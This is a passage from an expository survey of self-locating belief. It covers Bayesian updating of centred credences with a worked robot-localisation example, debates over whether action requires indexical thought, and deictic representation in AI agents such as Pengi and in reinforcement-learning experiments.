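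The simpler theory adds only who the believer is, so for Albert to believe that he himself is in the kitchen is just for him to believe that Albert is in the kitchen. But then Albert couldn't fail to know that he is Albert, because the proposition that Albert is Albert is trivial. Caie and Ninan prefer a theory with additional propositions about who each person is from the first-person point of view, so that an amnesiac can learn who he is. Both theories treat the pointer differently from Lewis, but both still need it, because someone who knew only which propositions Albert and Boris both believe couldn't work out which of them would say "I am in the kitchen".

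### When a certainty expires

The standard Bayesian rule for changing one's mind is *conditionalisation*. When an agent learns E, her new credence in any proposition A should equal her old credence in A given E:

- P₍new₎(A) = P₍old₎(A and E) / P₍old₎(E)

Lewis remarked in 1979 that decision theory would change very little if its possibilities were centred worlds. This holds for the god who sees a thunderbolt leave his hand, because he can conditionalise on what he sees, but conditionalisation causes problems when time passes.

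At 11:30 Perry's professor is certain that it is not yet noon. If his credence in A is 1, then his credence in "A and E" equals his credence in E for any E, so the fraction above equals 1. If he only ever conditionalises, he will therefore stay certain that it is not yet noon, and miss the meeting, even if he hears the clock strike twelve and sees his colleagues walk past his door. For the same reason, his credence that it is now noon starts at 0 and can never rise. The philosopher Namjoong Kim showed that Jeffrey's rule, which extends conditionalisation to uncertain evidence, doesn't help.

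Conditionalisation works well for hypotheses whose truth value never changes, such as "the atomic number of lead is 82", because an agent can gradually get closer to the truth about them. But at 11:30 the professor was certain of something that was true then and became false later, so he has to give up the belief without having found any error in it.

Since about 2008, philosophers have proposed many new rules for updating centred beliefs, largely in response to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about someone who wakes up without knowing what day it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares an agent's earlier and later selves to a speaker and a hearer, and sorts the rules by what the earlier self passes on to the later one.

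*Recentring* replaces each belief with a counterpart that suits the new time. In Kim's version, an agent's credence on Thursday that it rained yesterday should match her credence on Wednesday that it was raining that day. She works out her other credences from those matched in this way.

*Decentring* carries over only credences in uncentred propositions, such as "it rains on Wednesday". Joseph Halpern defends a rule of this kind. Sarah Moss and Stalnaker use propositions about a particular day, such as "it rains on that day". The agent can keep track of the day without knowing its name.

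*Restriction*, Michael Titelbaum's approach, also allows some centred beliefs to carry over, provided that the agent is certain, both before and after, that the beliefs' truth values don't change in between. For example, the professor could keep his belief that he works in a university, but not his belief that it isn't noon yet.

Most people who work on the problem agree that conditionalisation needs an amendment or supplement of this kind. Milano thinks a natural extension of the rule to centred propositions can preserve the essentials of Bayesian reasoning.

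### A robot on a ring

For example, a robot moves around a ring of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, with doors at cells 1 and 2. It has a correct map of the ring and always moves exactly one cell at a time, in numerical order and from 4 back to 1. Its sensor reports "door" or "no door" and is right 80% of the time. At the start, the robot has no idea where it is. It reads "door", moves one cell, and reads "door" again.

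| Credence in being at | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After the first "door" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After moving one cell on | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| After the second "door" | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The robot updates on each of the two readings by ordinary conditionalisation. For the first, it multiplies its credence in each cell by the probability of reading "door" there, which is 0.8 at cells 1 and 2 and 0.2 at cells 3 and 4. This gives 0.20, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, and dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives credences of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The move requires recentring. The robot's credence that it is now at cell 2 should equal its earlier credence that it was at cell 1, and so on round the ring. After the second reading the products are 0.08, 0.32, 0.08 and 0.02. Dividing by their sum, again 0.5,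 gives the robot a credence of 0.64 in being at cell 2.

Titelbaum's restriction gives the same answer without recentring. The truth value of "I started at cell 1" doesn't change as the robot moves, so the robot can conditionalise on both readings. If it started at cell 1, it has passed two doors, and the probability of reading "door" both times is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For the other starting cells, in order, the probabilities are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.16. These four numbers happen to add up to 1, so the robot's credence that it started at cell 1, and is therefore at cell 2 now, is 0.64. A decentrer could do the same calculation with "this robot was at cell 1 at noon". The three methods agree here because the robot knows how many moves it has made. The choice between them matters more for agents who may have lost count.

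The map is the same in every row of the table. Only the pointer changes, which here consists of the robot's credences over the cells. Stalnaker would say that a full description of the world includes the robot's path, so the robot is also unsure which world it is in. We could remove that uncertainty by putting a robot of the same model in each of the four cells and having them all move together. Each robot would then be unsure which of the four it was, and the arithmetic would be the same.

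If the second door is moved from cell 2 to cell 3 and the map is corrected to match, the ring looks the same after half a turn. A robot that starts at cell 1 then passes the same sequence of doors and blank walls as one that starts at cell 3, so any run of readings, however long, is equally likely from either cell. From a uniform start, the robot's credence in any one cell can never rise above one half. Even with a perfect sensor, a single reading of "door" would leave the robot with half its credence at cell 1 and half at cell 3, and its credence would stay evenly divided between two opposite cells however often it went round.

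This robot is in much the same position as the two gods, but its ignorance is easy to explain. It has a complete map of the ring, but its sensor responds only to a feature that the ring repeats. It could work out its location if someone hung a poster in cell 3 and gave it a sensor for posters, or if it had known at the start which cell it was in.

So far the robot has used a map it trusts to find its place, which Milano calls the "pathfinder" mode of reasoning. In the "cartographer" mode, an agent uses information about its own situation to find out what the world is like. Suppose the robot doesn't know which of the two rings it is on and starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. The probability of reading "door", moving on and reading "door" again is 0.25 on the ring with adjacent doors and 0.16 on the ring with opposite doors. The two readings, which also help the robot work out where it is,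 should therefore raise its credence that the doors are adjacent to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.16), or about 0.61.

### Senses with centres of their own

In these calculations the robot took "door" to mean that there was a door at its own cell. Schwarz (2026), in *Integrating centred information*, argues that an agent can't in general adopt the content of its experience in this way and conditionalise on it, even if its beliefs are centred. Sensory information is centred, since looking at a red wall may tell someone that there is a red wall about a metre ahead, but not who or when she is, because photoreceptors respond to light in the same way wherever and whenever it reaches them.

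The information from a sense organ is centred on the organ. When Schwarz holds a pencil close to his face, his visual system delivers something like "pencil about 5 cm ahead", and he comes to believe that there is a pencil about 5 cm in front of his eyes. The difference would matter more if someone removed his eyes, connected them to his brain by radio and put them in different places. One eye might signal a red wall and the other a snowy mountain, and he would be wrong to conclude that both were in front of him. If the radio signals from one eye took years to arrive, he would be wrong about the time as well. Schwarz admits that these cases are far-fetched, but our eyes really are in different places, and we hear thunder after we see the lightning.

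The robot would have the same problem if its sensor sat on a pole that reached one cell ahead. After the two readings of "door", the credence of 0.64 in cell 2 would be correct for the sensor's location, so the robot should have a credence of 0.64 that it is at cell 1 itself. If it took "door" to mean "door here", its pointer would be one cell too far ahead. With the doors back at cells 1 and 2, a second sensor in the robot's own cell, and no sensor errors, the sensor on the pole might read "door" while the other reads "no door". If the robot took both readings to be about its own cell, its beliefs would be contradictory. But if it tracks which sensor each reading came from, it can infer that it is at cell 4, the only cell without a door that comes just before a cell with one.

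One solution is to use multi-centred worlds again, this time with a marker for each eye, each ear and so on. When the left eye delivers "red wall ahead", the agent rules out every possibility in which no red wall is ahead of the left eye's marker. Schwarz thinks this would work, but multi-centred contents don't fit easily into standard Bayesian epistemology and decision theory, which he would rather not change.

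Schwarz therefore suggests using a single centre that picks out a whole object, including its parts, at a particular time, rather than a point in space. A creature with one eye can then update on "red wall ahead of my eye", which is an ordinary centred proposition about the creature. If a creature has several sense organs, each input channel needs a tag that shows which organ the signal came from, so it can update on "red wall ahead of organ A". Schwarz acknowledges that the tags would play much the same role as the extra centres. But the tags belong to the incoming signals, so the creature's beliefs can keep a single centre.

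Tags are enough only if the agent also has some information about where its organs are. In the single-centre account, this information is part of the agent's beliefs about itself and its surroundings, much as our second robot has to know that one of its sensors is a cell ahead. Sensor input is relative to the sensors, but the robot can use it to update credences about numbered cells on a map, so centred input doesn't require the model itself to have an egocentric format. Schwarz adds that it doesn't matter whether the agent regards the organ as part of itself. The robot could use a camera on the corridor ceiling in the same way, as long as it had some idea of where the camera was.

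## Whether action requires indexical thought

The example of the two hikers and the bear suggests that no agent can act on its beliefs unless some of them are self-locating. If this is true of every possible agent, the position claim follows.

One way to argue for the thesis is from the form of practical reasoning. In an example from Ninan (2019), in *De Se Attitudes and Action*, Mary flaps her arms because she wants Sam to laugh and believes that he will laugh if she flaps them. Perhaps every explanation of an action has the same pattern, where φ is something the agent might do and p is the result:

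- If I φ, then p.
- I desire that p.
- So, I should φ.

On this view, an agent always relies on a belief about what would follow if she herself did something, which she would express with "I". Ninan finds this "not wholly implausible" but sets it aside because he is interested in the contents of beliefs, and the presence of an "I"-belief in every explanation of action doesn't obviously tell us what its content is. Every explanation of this form also involves a conditional belief, and that tells us little about the contents of conditional beliefs. The thesis matters a good deal, however, to the separate question of what an agent needs in order to act. Critics have attacked it in several ways.

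### Private names

In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), the philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that an agent could do without indexicals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her argument using imagined creatures who each have a special name for themselves, which they use in all their self-locating thoughts and in no others. John's name for himself is "JP" and David's is "DL". Each name has the same referent whoever uses it, and we can suppose that the same is true of the rest of the creatures' language. When a bear attacks John, he thinks "A bear is attacking JP" and curls up.

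Egan and Titelbaum reply that if such creatures could exist, they would still have self-locating beliefs and would lack only the indexicals to express them. John could even repeat the messy shopper's mistake. He might believe that John Perry was making a mess, yet keep pushing his cart until he thought "JP is making a mess".

"JP" is John's name for himself because it is connected to his sensations and movements. A pain in his foot leads him to think that JP's foot hurts, and a decision that JP should sit down makes his own knees bend. If David used the same name in his thoughts without these connections, it would be just another name for John. The robots on the ring didn't even need a name for themselves, since the entry "position: cell 2" contained no name for the robot.

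"Indexical thought" can mean thought that uses a sign whose referent shifts from user to user, or it can mean a state with the right connections to its owner's senses and movements. Millikan's creatures have indexical thought only in the second sense, which is the only sense the position claim requires.

### Superman's torn sack

Gottlob Frege pointed out that a rational person can believe that Hesperus is a planet without believing that Phosphorus is, although both are names for Venus. Every theory of belief has to deal with such cases. Michael Devitt, Ofra Magidor, and Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have argued that the famous examples of self-locating belief are just more cases of this kind.

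Cappelen and Dever's *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) contains a close copy of Perry's story. A shopper is looking for Clark Kent, to tell him that he is making a mess. She keeps passing Superman but can't find Clark Kent. When she realises that Superman is Clark Kent, she stops looking and tells Superman to clean up after himself. A change of belief seems to explain her change of behaviour, just as it did for Perry, but her discovery isn't about herself.

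Ninan shows that other examples also have non-indexical parallels. Lauben might know of a man called Lingens, and also know that an amnesiac is wandering around the Stanford library, without realising that they are the same man. He could then believe that Lingens has been to Paris and the amnesiac hasn't. It is harder to find a parallel for the two gods, but a god who doesn't know that he is on the tallest mountain still resembles a mortal who doesn't know that Phosphorus is a planet.

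Morgan (2023) explains the sceptical view with an analogy from biology. Mammals native to Wyoming or France share important traits, such as warm blood and live birth, but they don't form a natural kind, because mammals in general share these traits. A sceptic can likewise argue that thoughts from a perspective don't form a natural kind, because their role in explaining action may be typical of thoughts in general.

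Egan and Titelbaum think this objection may succeed against Lewis's claim that we need a new kind of content, but not against self-locating beliefs themselves. On one theory of Frege's puzzle, people believe propositions under *guises*, which are ways of thinking about the things concerned. The guise that makes Perry's shopper stop can't be a description or "that man", for the reasons Perry gave. So a theory of guises still needs a special guise for thoughts about oneself.

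Torre and Weber (2019) argue in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles* that the two kinds of puzzle differ in ways that don't depend on a theory of guises. Objective information is enough to solve a Frege puzzle but not a puzzle about self-location. For example, someone could end the confusion about Superman by announcing that Superman is Clark Kent. Announcing that John Perry has the torn sack would help the shopper only if he knew that he was John Perry. They also point out that self-locating puzzles involve ways of thinking that people can't share. Anyone in the supermarket can think of Superman as "Superman", but nobody else can think of Perry the way he does when he thinks "I".

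The Superman story also involves some self-location. To tell Superman off, the shopper has to know that he is the man in front of her. Ninan remarks in his 2019 paper that it is hard to find an uncontroversial case in which non-self-locating beliefs and desires explain an action by themselves.

That paper also contains the best test of whether the two puzzles are the same. Ninan returns to the two hikers, now called Al and Betty, with the bear chasing Al. Al wants the bear to leave and thinks "If I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", so he rolls up. Betty wants it to leave too. Ninan asks whether she could have a belief that is true in exactly the same circumstances as Al's and has the same effect on what she does. She could think "If you roll up", "If Al rolls up" or "If the man in the red hat rolls up". Each is true exactly when Al's belief is, but none would make her roll up. "If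 I roll up, the bear will leave" might make her do so, but that belief is about Betty and could be false when Al's is true.

In an ordinary Frege case, one can always find a belief for the second person that is true in the same circumstances as the first person's and inclines them to the same action. Carl and Diane both want to visit Mark Twain's grave. Carl believes that Mark Twain is buried in Elmira, so he is inclined to go there. Diane believes that Samuel Clemens is buried in Elmira, but she does not realise that Clemens is Twain. She believes that Mark Twain is buried in Poughkeepsie, so she goes there. Her belief about Clemens is true in the same circumstances as Carl's belief, but it does not incline her to go to Elmira. To match Carl in both respects, Diane need only believe what she would express with his sentence, "Mark Twain is buried in Elmira". Ninan claims only to have made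 it plausible that this difference from cases like Al and Betty's holds in general. But the sceptics can hardly call Al and Betty's case a Frege puzzle, since neither of them has failed to recognise anyone.

### A god without a body

In another argument, this one directly about action, Cappelen and Dever imagine a god who can change the world just by thinking. When it thinks "The door is closed", the door closes. All its beliefs and intentions have contents that are true or false of the world as a whole. It seems able to do many things intentionally without ever thinking about itself.

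This god doesn't need to think about itself because it doesn't need any means to its ends. When people want a door closed, they have to walk over and push it, so they need to know what will happen if they push. The god's reasoning has no step of the form "If I φ, then p". Arguably the god doesn't even need to know what time it is. If it can make the door be closed at noon on a certain day just by thinking, it could have that thought at any hour.

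Agents with limited abilities don't all do the same thing when they want the same thing, and Cappelen and Dever explain this by differences in what the agents can do. Suppose Mike's trousers are on fire. Mike and his friend Andy both believe that Mike's trousers are on fire, and both want Mike to drop to the ground and roll. Mike drops and Andy doesn't, because only Mike can directly make Mike drop. Andy can at most shout at him. On this account, the two men don't need to differ in any belief or desire to act differently.

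Ninan objects that the explanation depends on describing actions in a way that names the agent. Only Mike can perform the action "that Mike drops to the ground", but anyone can perform the action of dropping to the ground, and it would be absurd to say that two people can never do the same thing. Andy can drop, and he shares the beliefs and desires that are supposed to explain why Mike drops. So Andy's inability to make Mike drop doesn't explain why Andy stays on his feet.

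A sceptic could answer that Andy's dropping to the ground wouldn't put out Mike's trousers. Ninan himself allows that people with the same beliefs and desires may act differently when an action is a poor way for one of them to reach the goal. But being able to do something useful isn't enough to make a person do it. Perry's shopper could have stopped the mess at any time by straightening his sack, but in the version with mirrors he went on chasing his own reflection. His abilities didn't change when he realised who it was.

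The sceptics would probably call the mirror case a Frege puzzle, and in a sense it is, since the shopper has to learn an identity. But that identity has to connect the man in the mirror with the way of thinking that controls the shopper's own hands. The sceptics' two explanations therefore fit different cases, and even together they don't show that an embodied agent could do without such a connection.

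One can imagine a person who could act without ever having to find out who he was. Suppose John's nervous system turned the bare intention "John curls up" into the movement, whether or not he knew he was John, and did nothing with "David runs". His nervous system would then treat "John" just as Millikan's creature treats "JP", so the pointer would still exist in his wiring, though not among his beliefs.

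### What a designer would have to build

In *So You Think You Exist?*, Ismael and Pollock (2006) ask what we would have to build into a robot for it to adopt goals, work out how to achieve them, and carry out its plans. They argue that a sophisticated robot would need a *de se designator*, an element of its thinking that works like "I" and refers to the robot without describing it.

Simple agents can do without "I". Ismael and Pollock describe a chess program that chooses its moves by reasoning about them. It has to distinguish the present position from positions that might follow, but tense is enough for that, as in "The position is B". It represents only one board, so it doesn't need "here". Its goal is that black wins, and it doesn't need to think "I am black" as long as the moves it chooses are black's. According to Ismael and Pollock, an agent that only watches a complicated environment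 needs "here" and "now", but it still doesn't need "I".

A robot that acts could perhaps refer to itself by a built-in description, such as "the first type 17 robot constructed". Its senses would locate things relative to the robot that fitted this description, and its goals would concern the same robot. This could work in surroundings the designer knew well in advance, but Ismael and Pollock call such a robot "brittle". If it found out that nothing fitted the description, it would have to give up all its sensory beliefs about where things were. They add that even a correct description wouldn't really work as a description. The robot couldn't be left to discover which object in view was the first type 17 robot, because it would need to use its senses before it could discover anything. The software would have to treat the description as the robot's own from the start.

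If a robot must cope with surroundings that its designer can't predict, no description is guaranteed to pick out that robot alone. Ismael and Pollock think such a robot needs a de se designator for two reasons. One is that its goals may be about itself. Most human goals are personal, like relieving one's hunger or enjoying one's summer holiday, and they think that even someone who wants world peace wants it in "my world". This reason wouldn't apply to a robot that cared only about the number of trees in Finland.

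The other reason is that such a robot would still need to know what it could do. Its designer might list its abilities in advance, but a more sophisticated robot has to learn them, because its skills and body can change. To learn that it can raise its arm, it must distinguish raising the arm from having someone else lift it. So it needs beliefs like "I am trying to raise my arm", memories of what happened when it tried before, and predictions of what will happen if it tries again. These must all use the same designator for the robot, or it couldn't use what it learned from past attempts to plan new ones.

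Ismael and Pollock also imagine a robot that has no clear location. Its electronics are in a box on the ceiling of a room, it sees through cameras fixed in the corners, and its hands ride around the floor on little carts. The cameras show the room in fixed coordinates, so the robot can't learn anything about itself from sight alone. But it can feel its hands moving, and it can work out which hands are its own by comparing what it feels with what it sees. It can then learn to relieve its "hunger" by backing them up to a wall socket to recharge. The robot could still make plans for the week even if someone replaced its hands every night.

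The robot on the ceiling needs no belief about where it is, and Ismael and Pollock doubt that it has a location at all. To act, it has to know which hands it controls. So the pointer an agent needs for action doesn't always mark a location the way the dot on a library plan does. The robot is also a counterexample to the format claim, that an agent's world model must be drawn from its own point of view, because it can act sensibly on a picture of the room that isn't.

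Nothing in Ismael and Pollock's argument counts against the idea that Millikan's private name could serve the same function as the de se designator. Suppose a factory gives every robot a different serial number, and one robot's goals, memories and sensory reports all use "R17" to refer to that robot. Ismael and Pollock say the robot most directly needs a dedicated symbol in its computer, which its programs treat in special ways, and "R17" could be that symbol. It also isn't brittle like the description, because it doesn't have to fit anything. If the robot found "R18" stamped on its back, it could carry on as before.

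The difference between a private name and "I" appears when someone copies the robot's software. Suppose the factory installs R17's programs and memory, unchanged, in a second robot. Thoughts containing "R17" will now move the second robot's arms. If "R17" in the second robot stands for the second robot, its referent depends on who is using it, so it is an indexical. If it still stands for the first robot, the second robot is acting on beliefs about a different machine. The second robot behaves the same either way. Ismael and Pollock say that the symbol needn't refer to anything for the robot to work properly, and they suggest that the human "I" may not refer either. This suggestion isn't essential to the argument from design, but it shows how little the need for a de se designator tells us about reference.

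Private names work less well for the present time than for oneself. John can call himself "JP" all his life, but he can use a name for noon as a name for the present only at noon. Ismael and Pollock similarly say that no single description could pick out the present at every instant. An agent could keep a long list of names for times and move down it as time passed, but its place on the list would then serve as a clock and give it the same information we express with "now".

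### Every agent, or only some?

If Cappelen and Dever's god is possible and really acts, not every possible agent needs self-locating beliefs. The example doesn't show that agents can do without them if their thoughts affect the world only through particular hands, wheels or pieces on a board. These agents need something to connect the world model they act on with the things they control and, if timing matters, with the present.

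The connection between an agent's picture of the world and its actions need not be a belief. A chess program can play black because someone connected its output to the black pieces, without being able to consider which side it is on. An agent has to reason about the connection if it may need to find out what it controls or what time it is, or may have been wrong about either. Ismael and Pollock's robot has to discover which hands are its own, so its designer can't rely on wiring alone. But their conclusion that such a robot needs a special symbol for itself assumes that agents like us think by manipulating mental symbols. They acknowledge that they don't argue for this assumption and that it may beg the question against some versions of connectionism, the view that cognition works through networks of simple units. A network might link its picture of the world to its own actions without a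 separate symbol for itself.

The thesis could be true of humans even if gods are a counterexample. Egan and Titelbaum suggest that humans may be built so that they can't act intentionally without self-locating attitudes. They ask whether this is an empirical question, and raise related questions about infants and animals. Their own evidence is a pattern across many attitudes and actions. A person's hopes, plans and worries are disproportionately about what will happen to one individual and what that individual can do, and they lead that individual, not others, to act. Self-locating beliefs explain this pattern well, but Egan and Titelbaum allow that another theory might too. They therefore argue that people probably have such beliefs, not that people couldn't act without them.

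## Representing things by their relation to the agent

An agent's need for a pointer doesn't settle the format claim, which is that the agent's model must describe things by their relation to the agent. The lecture notes *Situated Activity* contrast two kinds of entry in such a model. A conventional AI program might store "(at block-213 427 991)", which gives a block a name and coordinates. An entry like "the-block-I'm-pushing" has neither. It is a *deictic representation*, which picks a thing out by its present relation to the agent and what the agent is doing.

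### Bees without names

*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman 1987) introduced a program of the same name that used deictic representation to play the video game Pengo. *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (Agre 1988) describes the game, in which the player steers a cartoon penguin around a screen of ice cubes and bees. The penguin and the bees can kill each other by kicking ice cubes, but only the bees can kill by stinging. The bees tend to fly towards the penguin, but they change course at random every few seconds, so a player who rigidly follows a plan will probably lose.

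Pengi represents things using what Agre calls *entities*, such as the-bee-I-am-attacking and the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking. An entity is a role that something on the screen can fill. It is indexical because it involves a relation to this agent, and functional because it depends on what the agent is trying to do. A conventional program would instead have given each bee a name such as BEE-34, kept a record of where each one was, and reasoned from the record. An *aspect* is a condition on one or more entities, such as the-bee-I-am-attacking-is-running-away-from-me, and Pengi decides what to do by checking which aspects hold. The long names are only for human readers, since the part of Pengi that makes decisions consists entirely of logic gates and wires.

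A bee is the-bee-I-am-attacking because of what Pengi is doing with it. Pengi tracks the bee while moving the penguin behind one ice cube after another, looking for a shot, and the bee keeps that role for as long as Pengi is doing this.

Suppose an ice cube is next to the penguin and a bee is on the far side of the cube. If the-bee-on-the-other-side-of-this-ice-cube-next-to-me is closer to the cube than the penguin is, it could get there first and kick the cube at the penguin, so the penguin should move out of the way. Moving is less urgent if the bee is flying away from the cube. To write this rule in standard logic, a programmer would need variables ranging over all bees and ice cubes, with conditions such as the cube being next to the penguin and the bee being on the far side of the cube. Pengi's rule has no variables because it applies to whichever bee is in that position. Pengi's visual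 system still has to find the bee. If BEE-34 flies off and BEE-35 takes its place, the same circuit produces the same response.

Pengi can also do things that look planned. When no ice cube is in line with a bee, Pengi can sometimes put one there by kicking it against a second cube, which stops it. To check that this will work, Pengi's visual system starts from the first cube, moves along the direction of the kick, and puts a marker on the first thing it hits. After the kick, Pengi looks at the screen again. If it finds a cube in line with a bee and a clear path between them, it moves the penguin behind the cube and kicks. It has no stored plan in which this is the second step, so if the bee has left, Pengi does something else.

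On the definition used in this report, Pengi has at least a very small world model, because its check before the first kick is a prediction about what the kick would do. Agre denies that Pengi has a world model, but he considers a similar objection and admits that the line between simulating the world and running such visual routines is not clear-cut. His main reply is that Pengi's picture is relative to the retina and so isn't an *objective* world model, which leaves room for an egocentric one.

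### When two things fill one role

The rule about the bee behind the ice cube covers every bee because it doesn't specify which bee. For the same reason, Pengi can't tell whether the bee it is attacking now is the one it attacked a minute ago. Agre accepts this consequence. If Monday's cup, CUP-37, and Tuesday's cup, CUP-38, have no salient differences, an agent that represents only the-cup-I-am-drinking-from "simply won't be able to tell them apart". It also can't deal with two such cups at once, because that representation can pick out only one thing at a time.

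The opposite mistake is to miss that one thing fills two roles. At an outdoor café, Agre put his coffee mug on his newspaper to stop it blowing away. Later he lifted the mug to take a sip, and the newspaper blew away again. The mug was both the-cup-I-am-drinking-from and the thing holding down his paper, but he hadn't connected the two. He thinks people sometimes learn from such an experience to notice that the cup and the paperweight are the same object.

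One objection is that Pengi might need to follow a particular bee, perhaps because it was especially dangerous. Agre replies that naming the bee would be easier than keeping track of it. Anyone who tries to follow an arbitrary monster in a video game will find it nearly impossible. People cope with lookalikes by marking them or keeping them in special places, and if two things are indistinguishable, it usually doesn't matter which is which.

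That is often true, but a traveller whose suitcase looks like everyone else's ties a ribbon to it because it already matters to her which one is hers. The ribbon helps her find the suitcase, but it doesn't determine which suitcase she is trying to find. Agre allows that proper names are sometimes useful for this, but he treats them as part of natural language, which an agent could use alongside its deictic representations.

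Pengi needs little memory because it can see the whole board at all times. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman points out that its visual system stores some information, though its decision-making circuits store none. Agre writes that Pengi's success at Pengo proves nothing about making breakfast. *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* says that on larger tasks, a program without variables may need a prohibitive number of separate modules for an action with many uses.

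### The price in learning

Agre and Chapman wrote Pengi's rules themselves. It is harder to have a program learn such rules by *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries out actions and comes to prefer those that lead to reward. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, studied programs that choose what to look at. They found that such a program's internal representation often fails to distinguish different states of the world, a problem they called *perceptual aliasing*. The robot on the ring had similar trouble because its doors looked alike, but these programs can miss differences that they could have seen.

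Aliasing matters when two states look the same but require different actions. The learner can store only one estimate of an action's value for both states, so a success in one makes the action look better in the other, where it may be useless. Whitehead and Ballard showed that this destabilises standard reinforcement learning. They let the program look around before each action and changed the learning algorithm to suppress the effects of aliasing. This worked for a restricted class of problems.

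In 2002 Finney, Gardiol and colleagues compared deictic representation with a conventional alternative in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*. A simulated agent had to pick up a green block after removing anything on top of it. The conventional agent had an arbitrary name for every block and could perceive each block's colour and location, and the name of the block beneath it. The two deictic agents each had a point of focus and one movable marker. The "focused" agent saw the details of only the block in focus, while the "wide" agent also saw those of the marked block. The larger of the two test worlds contained one extra block as a distraction.

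| | Agent with names | Deictic agents |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying states, smaller world | 5,760 | 1,200 |
| Underlying states, larger world | 172,800 | 8,640 |
| Possible observations, smaller world | about 10 billion | 512 (focused) or 4,096 (wide) |
| Possible observations, larger world | about 3 trillion | 512 (focused) or 4,096 (wide) |
| Actions to choose from | 5 or 6 | 12 |
| Steps in the best solution | 4 | 9 |

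Given these numbers, Finney and colleagues expected the deictic agents to have an advantage, especially in the larger world. But with neural networks, the deictic agents did no better in the smaller world and fell further behind when the extra block was present. With a method that built a decision tree from the agent's recent history, the deictic agents learned faster at first. The agent with names made no progress with this method, but the deictic agents never did as well with it as that agent had done with the neural network.

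A deictic agent looking at a red block can't always tell what to do next. If the red block is still on top of the green one, the agent should pick it up, but if the agent has already moved it aside, it should look for the green block. An agent that has just looked up from the green block can tell that the red one is still in the way. But if it was looking at the table before it jumped to the red block, its recent history doesn't help. Finney and colleagues conclude that no amount of added history would remove the ambiguity in every case. An agent that looked around sensibly would collect more informative histories, but it has to learn to do so first.

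The choice of actions also affected learning. An exploratory action could move the focus, and then "pick up" would apply to a different block. The technical report *Learning with Deictic Representation* (2002) describes follow-up experiments without the actions that moved the focus to the marker or the marker to the focus. In these experiments, "pick up" took the top block of whichever stack the agent was looking at. The deictic agents then learned about as fast as the agent with names in the smaller world and slightly faster in the larger one, though in general none of the agents learned the best solution.

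This is rather weak evidence against egocentric representation, because the deictic agents differed from their rival in several ways. They had no names for blocks, saw much less of the scene, and had to control their own attention. An agent that knew every block's colour and position relative to the focus would represent the scene just as egocentrically, but it could tell whether the red block was on the green one. The aliasing came from how much the deictic agents left out. One remedy that Finney and colleagues suggest is to learn a model of how the world changes, including the parts the agent can't currently see, and use it to choose actions.

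Later researchers had more success with deictic descriptions that need not be centred on the agent. One method describes the effects of actions relative to a single "central" object. In 2018 a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS found that the experiments supported the claim that such descriptions are compact, and that they helped a learner transfer what it had learned to related tasks. Roboticists have also used "deictic" for images centred on the place where a robot's gripper will end up. These results suggest that learners can benefit from describing things by their relations to something relevant, whether or not that is the agent.

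### Does "in front" contain "of me"?

Agre's names for entities often include the word "I", but he stipulates that the representations have no internal structure. An agent's representation of the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty therefore has no part that stands for the cup or the drinker. It involves the agent only because it is connected to the agent's own drinking.

Perry had defended a similar view of some human thoughts in *Thought without Representation* (1986). He imagines a people who live in a place he calls Z-land. They have no name for it, never travel, and never hear from anyone elsewhere. When one of them sees rain, she says "It is raining", and the others close their windows and cancel their picnics. Her belief is true only if it is raining in Z-land, but Perry sees no reason to think that anything in her mind stands for Z-land. He calls the place an *unarticulated constituent*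 of what she says. The Z-landers can leave it out because they always respond to rain in the same place where they see it.

Philosophers disagree about how to describe such a belief. One could say that its content is just rain, which is true of some places and false of others, and should be evaluated at the place where the believer lives. Beñat Esnaola argues that this misreads Perry, who included Z-land in the truth conditions. *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* denies that "It's raining" expresses anything about a particular place. On that view, hearers look for a location because they care where it is raining, for instance because that determines whether they get wet. These disagreements matter for the theory of language, but on any of these views a Z-lander could manage without a mental label for her home.

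François Recanati applies a similar idea to the self in *Perspectival Thought* (2007). He distinguishes the content of a thought from its *mode*, such as perceiving or remembering. Someone who sees a cup in front of her and someone who remembers one may have thoughts with the same content. The mode makes the first thought about how things are around the thinker now and the second about how they were around her then, so the content of what she sees needn't include "of me, now". A robot could work in the same way if it stored "dock ahead" in one part of its memory for what its camera shows now and in another for what the camera showed yesterday. Its program would treat the two entries differently because of where they were stored.

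"In front" has to mean something different from "behind" even without "of me", and Gareth Evans explains the difference in terms of action. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he argues that hearing a sound on the left consists partly in being disposed to act in certain ways, such as turning left. The hearer doesn't first locate herself in space and then work out the sound's position from her own. But Evans thinks that links between perception and action amount to a representation of space, even egocentric space, only if the subject can connect them with a larger map of the world, which Pengi probably can't do.

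If Evans is right, a purely egocentric world model is impossible, because a model without a map wouldn't represent space at all. A robot designer could reasonably be unconcerned by this, since a robot that turns towards sounds and predicts where they will be after it turns can do its job whether or not it meets Evans's standard for thinking about places.

In *Past, Space, and Self* (1994), John Campbell calls concepts like "within reach" and "too heavy to lift" *causally indexical*, because to grasp them is to grasp their direct bearing on one's own actions. This notion is narrower than the causally indexical reference in the reference claim. An ape that grabs the fruit within reach and climbs for the rest is using such a concept, but it needn't think of the fruit as within *its own* reach. It would need a more detached understanding to compare its reach with another ape's.

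The format claim can therefore mean two things. It may require only that the agent's representations depend on its position and activity, as a Z-lander's belief about rain does. Or it may require the model to represent the relation between each thing and the agent, in which case the agent needs a representation of itself. Pengi and the Z-landers meet only the first requirement.

### When an agent has to represent itself

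Agents like these can leave themselves out of their representations as long as everything they represent concerns the place where they act. They have to include themselves when they compare viewpoints, make certain kinds of plans to go elsewhere, or learn from what others tell them.

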